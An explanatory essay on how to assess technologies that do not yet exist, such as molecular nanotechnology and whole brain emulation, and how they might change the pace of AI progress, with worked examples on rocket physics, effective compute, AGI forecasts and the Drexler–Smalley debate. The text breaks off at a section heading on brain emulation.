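# Assessing technologies that do not yet exist and could change the pace of AI

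## What it means to assess a technology before it exists

Most technology assessment deals with products that are already on sale or soon will be. A smaller body of work deals with technologies that nobody has built but that break no known law of physics, such as factories that place individual molecules, computer models of a whole human brain, and data centres in orbit. People who study the future of artificial intelligence are interested in these technologies because some could speed AI up, slow it down, or change who controls it. They are hard to assess because there is no prototype to test and no price to look up, and the people who know most about a proposed technology are often the ones who hope to build it.

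An assessor can make the problem manageable by taking five questions in order.

1. Does physics allow the technology?
2. Is there a development path, meaning a sequence of buildable steps from today's tools to the finished technology?
3. When could it arrive, and at what cost?
4. How much would it change AI progress, beyond the improvement that would have come without it?
5. What should anyone do differently?

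Taking the questions in this order saves work, because an assessor who finds that a machine would violate the conservation of energy doesn't need to estimate its price. It also helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that a technology is coming because physics allows it. Each question needs different evidence: physical calculation for the first, knowledge of laboratories and tools for the second, the records and accounts of past projects for the third, and a model of what AI progress depends on for the fourth. The answers also affect one another. A machine that promises a large gain attracts money, which can shorten its development, so an assessor who has estimated the gain may have to revise the date.

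### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, gave the name "exploratory engineering" to a method for assessing physical possibility. It involves designing and analysing a system that nobody can yet build, to learn what known physical law allows. In a passage quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), he likens it to conceptual design, the opening phase of an ordinary engineering project, but says it serves a different purpose. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering* (2010), it leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to the manufacture of a product, as in standard engineering.

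This changes what makes a design good. An exploratory engineer can pick a crude design because it is easy to analyse, and make every part several times stronger than it needs to be, so that errors in her estimates do not invalidate the conclusion. An ordinary engineer has less freedom to do this, because a workshop must be able to follow the drawings now, and competition on performance and price pushes safety margins down.

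In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo used the title phrase as another name for exploratory engineering, and described its aim as finding out what people can and cannot possibly build. He compared it to theoretical computer science, where theorists start from an abstract computer, the Turing machine, and work out which problems are easy, hard or impossible for it, leaving the hardware to others. Exploratory engineers start from mature, well-tested physics and do the same for machines in general.

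Szabo excludes designing wormholes from the practice because the physics is too new. He also excludes postulating a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because it would take a scientific theory that nobody has, and guessing at future theories is a different task from designing with present ones. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard make a similar distinction within computer science. They exclude the original version of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally rational agent, because no computer can run it even in principle, and they admit only variants that a finite computation could carry out.

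A successful exploratory design gives a lower bound, showing that future technology can do at least as much as the design does. A better design may exist that nobody has thought of, and the eventual builders will probably choose a different one. Upper bounds are harder to establish, because showing that no machine could do a job requires ruling out every possible machine. Drexler discusses this distinction in an appendix on method in his 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*.

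Assessing a technology before it exists means asking whether it *can* happen, which Szabo insists is separate from predicting whether it *will*. Drexler, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, contrasts the "time-bound consequences of human actions" with the "timeless implications of known physical law". In this field, "feasible" therefore means only that known physics permits a technology, even if nobody knows how to make it or would profit from it.

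Szabo also claims that no new discovery would invalidate designs of this kind, since they rest on theories that experiment confirmed long ago. That seems too strong, because a designer working from sound theory can still leave something important out of the model of the machine, such as a side reaction or a source of friction. The wide margins matter so much because they allow for errors like these.

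The record includes clear successes. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who pointed out in 1959 that known physics would let someone write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the entire Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also cite Alan Turing, who described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone worked out how to build them. Exploratory engineers themselves return most often to the example of the rocket.

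### The rocket equation of 1903

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds that space travel requires. He derived an equation for the motion of a rocket, used it to compare fuels, and found that liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen could make a rocket fast enough but gunpowder could not. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, retells this argument.

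The equation is short enough to use here:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Δv is the total change of speed that the rocket can give itself. The exhaust speed, vₑ, is how fast the burnt fuel leaves the nozzle. The rocket's mass is m₀ with full tanks and m₁ with empty ones, and ln is the natural logarithm. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio that a journey demands:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance during the climb add roughly 1.6 km/s to the speed change a rocket needs, bringing the total to about 9.4 km/s. The calculations below use modern round figures for exhaust speed.

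| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s | Share of lift-off mass left in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 12% |
| Modern composite solid fuel | 2.6 km/s | 37 | 2.7% |
| Gunpowder | 0.8 km/s | about 127,000 | 0.0008% |

Exhaust speed is in the exponent of the rocket equation, so a fuel whose exhaust is five or six times slower requires about 15,000 times the launch mass. Even with the best workmanship, a gunpowder rocket would have to burn 127 tonnes of powder to put one kilogram, including the casing, into orbit.

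Hydrogen leaves 12 per cent of the rocket's mass for tanks, engines and cargo together, which is tight but workable. Showing how it can work is the engineering half of exploratory engineering. If the tanks and engines weigh 15 per cent as much as the fuel, a single-stage rocket of 100 tonnes fails, because its 88 tonnes of fuel need 13 tonnes of structure and only 12 tonnes remain. If the same rocket has two stages, each supplying half the speed change, and drops the first when it is empty, about six tonnes of cargo reach orbit. The 15 per cent is a pessimistic guess about the weight of metal, chosen to leave a conservative margin, and the two-stage rocket still works. In the passage that Futurismic quotes, Drexler says that engineers of the early twentieth century could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably well, long before anyone had the skills to make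 them. On that basis, those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

A verdict that a technology can work needs only one design that works and remains true afterwards, but a verdict that it cannot work may last only until somebody invents an alternative, unless it rests on the physics alone. The middle row of the table gives an example. *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets* (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025) reports that by 1908 the American physicist Robert Goddard had set aside solid fuels, along with magnetic, atomic and cannon launch, as impractical given the state of technology. He was right about the fuels he had, but chemists later developed solid fuels much better than gunpowder, and these put satellites into orbit.

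Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, the British writer who proposed communication satellites about 19 years before they worked. A satellite at the right height above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it appears fixed in the sky. Three such satellites can relay radio, telephone and television signals almost everywhere. Epoch AI concedes that it picked both cases because they came true.

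### From feasible to built

Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper showed that a rocket could reach outer space, but nothing in its argument would have let a reader guess that this would take 41 years. Drexler, in an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, describes the interval as decades of steady progress in a set of key technologies. The builders also didn't start with Tsiolkovsky's best fuel, liquid hydrogen, which is hard to handle. By Launius and Coopersmith's account, Goddard was left with less efficient liquids that were easier to handle, one of which powered his first flight in March 1926.

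Finding such a route is a separate task. Szabo, crediting Tim May, uses the term "product desert" for the stretch between today's tools and the finished technology in which nothing earns money. A development path can pay for itself if it has saleable products at every step, as computer chips did, but otherwise it needs a funder willing to wait. *Nanosystems* uses backward chaining to find a route. It starts from the finished system, identifies a slightly simpler system that could build it, then one that could build that, and continues until it reaches equipment that laboratories already own. Even a complete chain may be long. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler calls the physical principles of his own proposal straightforward but says that the chain of required developments remains long.

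Estimating dates and costs requires another kind of evidence. For dates, one source is a reference class, a set of past projects similar enough to the new one that their durations could inform a forecast. Tsiolkovsky's 41 years and Clarke's 19 would make a poor reference class, for the reason Epoch AI concedes. For costs, Szabo proposed "exploratory business plans", which are cost projections and cash-flow spreadsheets for ventures that nobody could yet start. He wrote one for mining gold on Mars, assuming that the ores there are about as rich as those of prehistoric Earth. The plan was meant to show which assumptions would have to come true before the venture made money, rather than to attract investors. Such plans help distinguish promising areas, which Szabo called "fertile valleys", from unpromising ones.

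Epoch AI defends the practice with the related observation that it is easier to show that a technology could plausibly be engineered, given enough resources, than to predict when it will be. That is true, but AI policy often depends on the date, so a finding of feasibility settles little by itself.

### How an unbuilt machine could affect AI

A technology that passes the tests of physics, path and cost still needs a way to affect AI, and there are five main ones.

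The most direct way a technology could change the pace of AI is by making computation cheaper or more plentiful. Companies make AI systems by running enormous calculations, and new kinds of chips or quantum computers might change what those cost. A technology could also supply more energy, as satellites in constant sunlight might do for data centres. It could produce another kind of mind, as whole brain emulation would if a computer could run a faithful copy of a person's brain. It could speed up research itself, so that all these other advances arrive sooner. Or it could leave the total amount of computing power unchanged but shift who controls it. This would happen if China learned to build the machines that print the most advanced chips, since a single Dutch company makes those machines today.

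*Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is the widest survey of candidates. It began as a project for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and collects developments that might come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Daniel Kokotajlo calls the list a brainstorm and says that he spent little time on any one entry. It has 47 items in six groups, and he labels 31 of them as developments that could affect how long advanced AI takes to develop. The hardware entries include optical computing, chips modelled on neurons, quantum computing and carbon nanotube transistors. Other entries include brain scanning, brain tissue grown in a dish and trained to do useful work, drugs that sharpen researchers' minds, lie detectors that let companies or individuals make credible commitments, and cheap fusion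 energy. Many entries are not technologies, such as a large war, an economic collapse or a leak of a leading laboratory's research. Several would slow AI down. For example, if ordinary chips stopped improving, any given AI capability would arrive later, and energy and raw materials would make up more of the cost of computing.

Some technologies on the list now exist. In June 2020, Kokotajlo listed code-completion software as a possibility that might multiply productivity, and programmers now use it daily. Brain emulation, also on the list, remains far off. Being listed is therefore very little evidence of how likely a technology is or how large its effect would be, and measuring the size of that effect requires a unit.

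The usual unit is effective compute, the amount of computation available for AI multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If a laboratory gets ten times as many chips and also finds a way to train the same system with a tenth of the computation, its effective compute grows a hundredfold. Researchers count this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they can add gains from different sources instead of multiplying them. In this example, the laboratory gains two orders of magnitude, one from chips and one from efficiency.

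Counting this way also turns a technical improvement into time. Suppose that effective compute is already growing by one order of magnitude a year, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. A new chip that at a stroke gives ten times the computation for the same money then brings every later milestone forward by a year, at most. A threefold improvement is about half an order of magnitude, and buys nearly six months. In general:

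time gained = log₁₀(improvement) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

Two corrections nearly always shrink the answer. The first accounts for the existing trend. If a new chip is ten times better than today's but takes five years to reach the market, and ordinary chips improve threefold in that time, its gain over trend is about 3.3. At one order of magnitude a year, that is worth about six months rather than twelve. The second correction is for bottlenecks. A bottleneck is the part or input that sets the speed or cost of the whole, and improving anything else does little. When Kokotajlo considered cheap resources in 2020, his impression was that energy, raw materials and unskilled labour together made up less than half the cost of computing. If so, making all three free would not even double the computation that a dollar buys, a gain worth under four months at the same rate. His reasoning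 is about prices, however. Where a company cannot get a power connection for years at any price, energy limits the amount of computing directly, and a new source could be worth far more than its share of the cost.

Effective compute does not capture every way a technology could affect AI. A change in who can make advanced chips may matter a great deal even if the world's effective compute stays the same, because, as Kokotajlo notes, a country that controls the supply of hardware can restrict AI research elsewhere. Timing can also matter as much as quantity. Kokotajlo describes a "hardware overhang", in which large amounts of computing hardware already exist when someone first writes the software for a powerful AI system, so its owners can run it at great scale almost at once. If the same chips arrived after the software, the system would be introduced more slowly.

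### Why the date of AGI is the yardstick

A technology that arrives after AGI cannot affect how AGI comes about, including when AGI is built and who builds it first. It may still matter enormously for other reasons. Estimates of development time also become less reliable after AGI, because they assume that human researchers do the work, and AI systems may do it instead. An assessor of any technology on Kokotajlo's list therefore has to compare its expected date with the expected date of AGI.

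That date is widely disputed, partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. On 26 July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which it defines as one system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. It showed October 2032 for its "first general AI system", which must also pass a much harder Turing test and assemble a model car from instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute has a more demanding standard for professional work, AI that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its June 2026 report, the median expert put that at 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate predictions, at 2047, both assuming it happens before 2100. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median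 expert is substantially underestimating progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, forecast a different event, an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he gave this a roughly 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028.

The earliest and latest of these dates are more than twenty years apart, and most of the technologies in question would arrive between them. A machine due in 2038 would come after AGI by either Metaculus date, but a decade before it by the institute's. An assessor can handle this disagreement by using a probability. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI comes after 2038, then a machine that arrives on time in that year has a 30 per cent chance of arriving early enough to count, and she should discount the gain she has calculated accordingly. A technology that speeds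 up AI also brings the date of AGI closer, which leaves less time for the next technology.

Kokotajlo's list comes with a web page, made with Asya Bergal, where readers enter the probability that each entry happens in a strategically relevant way before advanced AI. The page then draws a random future from those numbers. When Kokotajlo tried it, the futures were so strange that he decided his probabilities were too high. Even a 20 per cent chance for each of 47 entries means expecting about nine of them to happen. The tool treats the entries as independent, which they are not. To reduce this problem, he suggests moving forward five years at a time and revising the probabilities after each step. The list's premise was that almost everyone expects the world to be importantly different by the time AGI arrives. When a reader replied that they expected a world much like today's by default, Kokotajlo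 granted that he might have been overconfident.

What someone should do with an assessment depends on the decisions they face. *Nanosystems*, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard quote it, argues to science funders that exploratory engineering can reveal unexpected rewards from a line of research and so "improve the allocation of scientific resources". Szabo wanted long-range public planning to consider its results alongside other options. He also had in mind the private decision of whether to pay to have one's body frozen after death in the hope that future machines could repair it. In AI, a government that expects a rival to make its own advanced chips within five years has less reason to rely on export controls. AI safety researchers might change what they work on if the first AGI were likely to be a copied human brain, because, as Kokotajlo points out, that would call for a different kind of safety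 work. An assessment can also reasonably lead to no action if the technology would come too late or have too small an effect to matter, or if none of its readers can speed it up or slow it down.

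## Molecular nanotechnology: a design without a known way to build it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things by moving reactive molecules to chosen positions, where they bond to the object being built. Drexler also calls it atomically precise manufacturing. A factory would contain enormous numbers of tiny machines, each adding a few atoms at a time, and would make goods large enough to pick up. The technology matters for AI mainly because these factories could make computers.

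Chemists normally make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. They steer the outcome with heat, catalysts and the choice of ingredients. In mechanosynthesis, the process at the centre of Drexler's proposal, a machine would instead hold one molecule and press it against a particular spot on another. Ribosomes, the parts of living cells that make proteins, already do something close to this when they join amino acids one by one in a specified order.

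Drexler's machines would be made of stiff, diamond-like solids instead of protein, and would work in a vacuum instead of water. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded in 1986, explains the appeal by contrasting strong materials such as diamond and ceramics, which people can shape only coarsely, with biological structures, which are intricate but weak and perishable. Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), written at the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that most of what companies now sell as nanotechnology has little to do with Drexler's designs. It also contains the most explicit probability estimates for molecular nanotechnology.

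### The calculations in *Nanosystems*

Drexler's MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), contains much of the analysis he published the next year as *Nanosystems*. The book opens with a list of capabilities he considered physically possible. They include positioning a reactive molecule to within about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), assembling a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds, and executing 10¹⁶ computer instructions per second per watt. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) checked the list item by item while preparing to attempt some of the experiments himself.

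Heat is the main obstacle to precise positioning. At room temperature every part of a machine jitters, and an arm that jitters too far will sometimes put a molecule in the wrong place. In the simplest treatment the arm behaves like a spring, and the typical size of the jitter is

σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and k_s is the stiffness of the arm, in newtons of force per metre of bending. A stiffer arm jitters less, and the chance of a large error falls much faster than the jitter. The table gives the chance that a room-temperature arm is off by 0.154 nanometres, the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond, along any one direction.

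| Stiffness of the arm | Typical jitter | Chance of being one bond length off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 1 in 60 |
| 5 N/m | 0.029 nm | 1 in 11 million |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 27 trillion |

A tenfold increase in stiffness can turn a useless machine into a very reliable one, which is why Drexler designs with diamond-like solids. The need for stiffness also helps explain why the arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms, although it handles only a few at a time. However, the formula covers only the arm, and a commenter on Snodin's post objects that a stiff arm helps little if the object it is working on wobbles.

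A molecular factory would need a great many arms to work at a useful speed. By the arithmetic in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, one arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a single gram. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so placing them individually at that rate in 10,000 seconds would take 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. At 4 million atoms each, those arms would together weigh less than half a gram, so the rest of the factory's mass could go to power, cooling and the machinery that joins small pieces into large ones.

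Drexler calls this joining process convergent assembly. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) quotes his illustration, in which robots build a car from a thousand parts, each of which smaller robots have built from a thousand smaller parts, and so on down. Only ten levels of assembly would separate the car from molecules. In Drexler's worked example, a one-kilogram factory makes a kilogram of product, which could be another factory, in about an hour and gives off 1.1 kilowatts of heat. Rintamaki finds nothing wrong with the sums but doubts the result, because nobody is close to building anything like this and the figures depend on Drexler having thought of most of the ways the moving parts lose energy.

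The computer in *Nanosystems* is mechanical. A sliding rod with a knob on it crosses a second rod at right angles, and the position of the first determines whether the second can move. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* explains that this blocking is enough to build logic gates, the elements that carry out a computer's basic operations. Each gate would take up about 16 cubic nanometres, compared with nearly 14,000 for Rintamaki's rough model of a gate on a 2024 chip, a cube 24 nanometres across. The rods would take about 0.1 nanoseconds to switch, around 100 times as long as modern logic gates, but each switch would waste less than 10⁻²¹ joules.

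Someone who owned such a factory would probably use it to make electronic computers. Drexler analysed rods because quantum effects make very small electronic devices hard to model, and he accepted a worse machine so that he could calculate its performance more reliably. Rintamaki could not find an explicit derivation of the 10¹⁶ figure, but it is consistent with the figure for a single gate. At 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, each instruction uses 10⁻¹⁶ joules. That is enough to switch 100,000 gates, which is plausibly enough for a simple processor.

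### What such a computer would be worth to AI

Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in wide use, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second on roughly 1,000 watts, or 2.25 × 10¹² operations per joule. Drexler's computer would execute over 4,000 times as many instructions for the same energy. The B200 handles four-bit numbers four times as fast, so the ratio falls to about 1,100 if the AI system can work with them. An instruction on a simple processor and an operation on an AI chip are different units of work, and a multiplication may take several instructions, so a thousandfold is a fair round number. Rintamaki's figures for single gates give the same ratio, since he puts a present-day gate at about 10⁻¹⁸ joules.

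A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude. If effective compute is growing by one order of magnitude a year, the gain would bring later milestones forward by three years, provided that energy is the main limit on AI and the new computers arrive all at once.

This advantage was much larger when *Nanosystems* came out in 1992. A leading microprocessor then executed roughly ten million instructions per joule, which put Drexler's design ahead by a factor of about a billion. Chipmakers have since closed most of the gap, partly by building chips that do little except the simple arithmetic AI needs. If AI chips keep doubling in efficiency every two years, they will gain another factor of a thousand in about twenty years, and computers from a molecular factory that opened in the mid-2040s would have almost no energy advantage. Silicon may reach physical limits before then, which would preserve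 more of the advantage.

Cheap manufacturing could matter more than the efficiency of the computers it produces. According to Snodin, Drexler expects production to cost a dollar a kilogram or less, whereas an AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. If a chip cost little more than its raw materials, computing would be limited by power, cooling and the availability of good designs. Snodin very tentatively guesses that better and cheaper computers would arrive before the technology's other major effects, such as new weapons.

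### Fingers, water and friction

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The "fat fingers" objection was that a machine must control all of the ten or so atoms around a reaction, and that so many manipulators cannot fit into so small a space. The "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and stay there.

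Drexler replied in open letters and then in an exchange with Smalley that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. He argued that his machines, like ribosomes, would have no such fingers. A tool only has to hold the reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, because ordinary chemical bonds already hold the surrounding atoms. Against the second objection, he cited experiments in which researchers had used microscopes to place single atoms. A designer can also choose a tool that bonds to the cargo less strongly than the product does, so that the cargo transfers on contact. Rintamaki thinks that Drexler won the debate, and Drexler did win the argument about fingers.

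Smalley made a better argument in the 2003 exchange. If the machines resemble ribosomes, he wrote, they need water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or crystalline silicon. If they work without water, Drexler had to explain why pushing two molecules together would produce the intended reaction and no other. Drexler answered that mechanical control replaces what the water and the enzyme do in a cell, by keeping unwanted molecules apart and holding the intended ones in the right orientation.

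An experiment from the same year partly supports Drexler. A Japanese group used an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very fine tip, to remove single silicon atoms from a crystal and put others back by mechanical contact, at 78 kelvin (about −195 °C). This shows that mechanical force can do precise chemistry for one element, on one surface, at very low temperature, but *Nanosystems* relies on many different reactions, each with a tiny error rate.

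Friction may be a more serious problem for AI. The commenter who raised the wobbling workpiece also reports that nested carbon nanotubes, some of the best bearings available at this scale, seem to have friction orders of magnitude above Drexler's numbers. Rintamaki says that further study of mechanical computers has revealed more ways for them to lose energy. A machine with more friction than planned could still run, only slower or hotter, but the friction would reduce its thousandfold energy advantage over an AI chip.

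Snodin is somewhat reassured that no one has convincingly refuted the design in three decades. His commenter replies that scientists who conclude it won't work have little reason to publish, since the paper wouldn't help their research or careers. Snodin still counts the lack of a refutation as some evidence, but it can't be strong evidence if the commenter is right.

*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review by the US National Research Council that Congress had requested, accepted that theorists could calculate the performance of such factories. But it judged that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies builders would be able to achieve, or which line of research would lead there. It recommended funding researchers who could link experiments to the theory.

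### The product and the path

These two questions often get mixed up. In *Small, but Determined*, a study of how nanotechnologists talk about the future, Mody (2004) describes how some of them argue that nature's molecular machines show such machines are possible, so scientific progress will inevitably let people imitate them, and that the imitations will transform the world as thoroughly as life did. The existence of ribosomes supports only the first claim, that molecular machines are possible.

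MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article sympathetic to Drexler, gives an example of how long the second step can take. Engineers had the idea of the electrical relay in the 1820s, and the idea of a mechanical computer that follows a stored program came a few years later, but no one combined relays and programs in a working computer until about 1940.

Snodin divides the claim about the product into three grades, which makes it easier to assess. The lowest is any system of atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful products. Such systems can exist, since ribosomes are an example. The middle grade is Drexler's kind of system, with stiff parts that work fast in a vacuum and feed larger assembly machines. Snodin gives it about a 50 per cent chance of being possible, since there might be no suitable arrangements of the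 available atoms, for instance. The top grade must also make a wide range of high-performance goods for $1,000 a kilogram or less, and produce its own weight in three days or less. He gives this grade a 5 to 25 per cent chance of being possible.

These standards are far looser than Drexler's own, which are a dollar a kilogram and three hours. Snodin's broadest category, "advanced nanotechnology", covers anything with roughly the capabilities of the top grade, however it works. He gives it a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being possible for a sufficiently advanced civilisation, leaving economics aside. His probabilities for 2040 refer to this category.

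In a 1981 paper, Drexler argued that learning to design proteins would let people build molecular machinery able to position reactive groups of atoms precisely. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* lays out a path in stages, according to its table of contents. First, building blocks come together by random motion in a liquid, or a microscope tip puts them in place, to form simple machines that work in solution. Later machines have a dry, inert interior where diamond-like materials become possible, and they lead to the full factory. But nobody knows how to build the simple machines in the middle of this path, and Snodin sees few commercial uses for the first steps, so there is little revenue to fund the attempt.

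The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes his schedule. On his blog Overcoming Bias in 2013, he guessed that researchers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no sign of acceleration, which left one to three centuries to go. He also found no argument for Drexler's expectation that the technology would arrive suddenly. A finished factory could do many things quickly, but people could still take a long time to build it. Hanson's percentages are uncertain because there is no agreed way to measure progress towards a machine that nobody knows how to build, and he asked for more expert estimates.

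### How far laboratories have got

Researchers are pursuing two approaches. The "hard path" uses scanning probe microscopes, which can image and move single atoms, to build stiff structures directly. The "soft path" starts with proteins, DNA and similar molecules that assemble themselves in liquid.

The hard path began at IBM, where researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface at 4 kelvin and published the result in 1990. Rieder (2002) describes a complete chemical reaction sequence driven by a microscope tip, in which the experimenters broke molecules apart, moved the pieces and bonded them into new molecules, one at a time. The silicon experiment followed in 2003. In 2008 a theoretical study proposed a minimal set of tools for building diamond, but as of Rintamaki (2024), nobody had published a direct experimental follow-up.

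More recent work has begun to address an old problem with these microscopes, that the operator rarely knows the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), researchers fixed specially made molecules to a silicon surface and used them to image the tip, and then to pull hydrogen atoms off it repeatedly. Removing hydrogen from a chosen spot is one of the basic reactions that diamond-building schemes require.

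Mechanosynthesis is still very far from producing a factory. Rintamaki lists five milestones: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. In his 2024 account, only the first had clearly been reached, and mechanosynthesised motors did not exist. A microscope that placed one atom every second would be a million times slower than Drexler's arm. By Snodin's comparison, it would have a mass of at least 0.1 grams, while each atom it moved would weigh about 10⁻²³ grams.

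The soft path has moved faster, helped by AI. In 2025 David Baker's protein design laboratory at the University of Washington reported new serine hydrolases, enzymes that split certain chemical bonds. Their backbones matched the computer designs to within an average of 0.1 nanometres, which is about the precision described in *Nanosystems*. But each enzyme carries out one kind of reaction on whatever suitable molecule drifts into it, whereas Drexler's machine would take instructions about what to place and where.

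DNA structures come closer to a programmable arm. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that swings to chosen positions under an electric field. It works in water, carries molecules rather than building with them, and is much too floppy for making diamond. When Snodin wrote in 2022, nobody had shown positional assembly with a protein structure. He thought doing so was perhaps the first step on the soft path, and that a project he knew of might soon achieve positional assembly with DNA.

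He also guessed that only $10 million to $100 million a year was being spent on research well aimed at advanced nanotechnology. Most of it supported the hard path, at the American company Zyvex and in a project at Canadian Bank Note, although he thought the soft path was more promising. Slow progress on so little money is weak evidence that the goal is out of reach. Rintamaki similarly notes that after the Smalley debate, American funding went almost entirely to other kinds of nanotechnology, and many scientists dismissed Drexler's kind as pseudoscience.

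### Snodin's estimates

Snodin puts the overall chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 at 4 to 5 per cent, and the chance that it arrives by then without transformative AI coming first at 1 to 2 per cent. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Unlike AGI, the term is defined by the AI's effects rather than its abilities.

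He got from the first figure to the second by adding the chance that transformative AI arrives and then develops the technology:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (advanced nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (it follows by 2040) ≈ 3%

The 1 to 2 per cent has no such calculation behind it, and Snodin calls it "very made up". He weighed slow progress, the size of the engineering problem and the lack of early products against a plausible soft path, the chance of a well-funded effort, and better molecular modelling. A former colleague who had also studied the subject guessed 1 per cent for roughly the same event.

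If molecular nanotechnology is possible, Snodin's median date for it is around 2110. He thinks researchers have come perhaps 10 per cent of the way in 35 years. At that rate the rest would take another 315 years, so his median date already implies that progress will be three or four times faster on average.

The commenter quoted earlier put the chance of success by 2040 below 1 in 10,000, since it would take several breakthroughs in a row from a small number of researchers. Snodin agreed that the world was not on track but doubted that anyone could justify so much confidence. Another commenter, who had once worked at a startup in the field, thought that about a billion dollars and an organisation as competent as the Apollo programme could do it in under ten years, though he could not say what would bring that about. All three think that present efforts won't succeed, but they differ over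 how likely a much larger effort is to replace them.

Snodin expects plenty of warning. In his median case, the work would be obvious for many years, with companies and universities competing openly, as they do in AI. He thinks even a secret government project would probably be noticed, because the relevant academics would stop publishing. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, whose 2022 profile of the subject draws heavily on his work, says the formation of commercial research companies would be another sign.

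Snodin himself cautions that if the technology does arrive by 2040, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast, perhaps because the hard path turned out to be easy or because AI accelerated the research. Those cases would also give the least warning.

### If AI does the research

The main route Snodin had in mind for his 1 to 2 per cent already involves AI that is too weak to count as transformative but can greatly speed up the relevant science. This is worth taking seriously because AI has already changed protein design, where the soft path starts. The field also has few researchers, so automated ones could multiply the effort many times over. A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias objected to his forecast on the same grounds, accepting a century or two if human minds do the work but not if machine intelligence plays a large part.

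The opposing argument is that the bottleneck is experimental work rather than thinking. Snodin's sceptical commenter expects little from machine learning, because the structures are nothing like those that existing models have learned from. Physical simulation can't easily make up for this, because the accurate methods are only good to within a few per cent even for easy properties, and simulations of motion are hard to extend beyond picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Rintamaki concludes that designing a large device with so many parts would take serious experimentation even with much better AI models. An AI system could run many laboratories at once, but somebody would have to build the microscopes first, and each stage has to work before anyone can use it to build the next.

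The disagreement is over the 40 per cent in Snodin's calculation, the probability he gives that the technology follows transformative AI by 2040. His 16 per cent for transformative AI itself dates from 2022, and many forecasters would now put it higher. Raising it to 50 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, lifts this part of the estimate from 3 to 10 per cent. If slow experiments then reduce the 40 per cent to 10, the estimate falls back to 2.5 per cent. In all of these cases advanced nanotechnology comes after transformative AI and so cannot hasten it. To come first, it would have to be developed in the time before transformative AI arrives. Earlier AI shortens that time and so makes this less likely, unless weaker systems speed up the laboratory work enough to compensate.

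## Whole brain emulation: splitting one hard problem into measurable parts

Whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a computer model of it that works the same way. An emulated human mind could be copied, paused or sped up. Emulation would also be a route to AGI that doesn't require anyone to work out how intelligence arises.

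Progress is easier to measure in whole brain emulation than in molecular nanotechnology. Researchers can count the neurons they have mapped and recorded, test their models against living animals, and practise on worms and flies before they attempt larger brains. But good progress on one part of the problem is weak evidence of progress on the others.

### What an emulation has to reproduce

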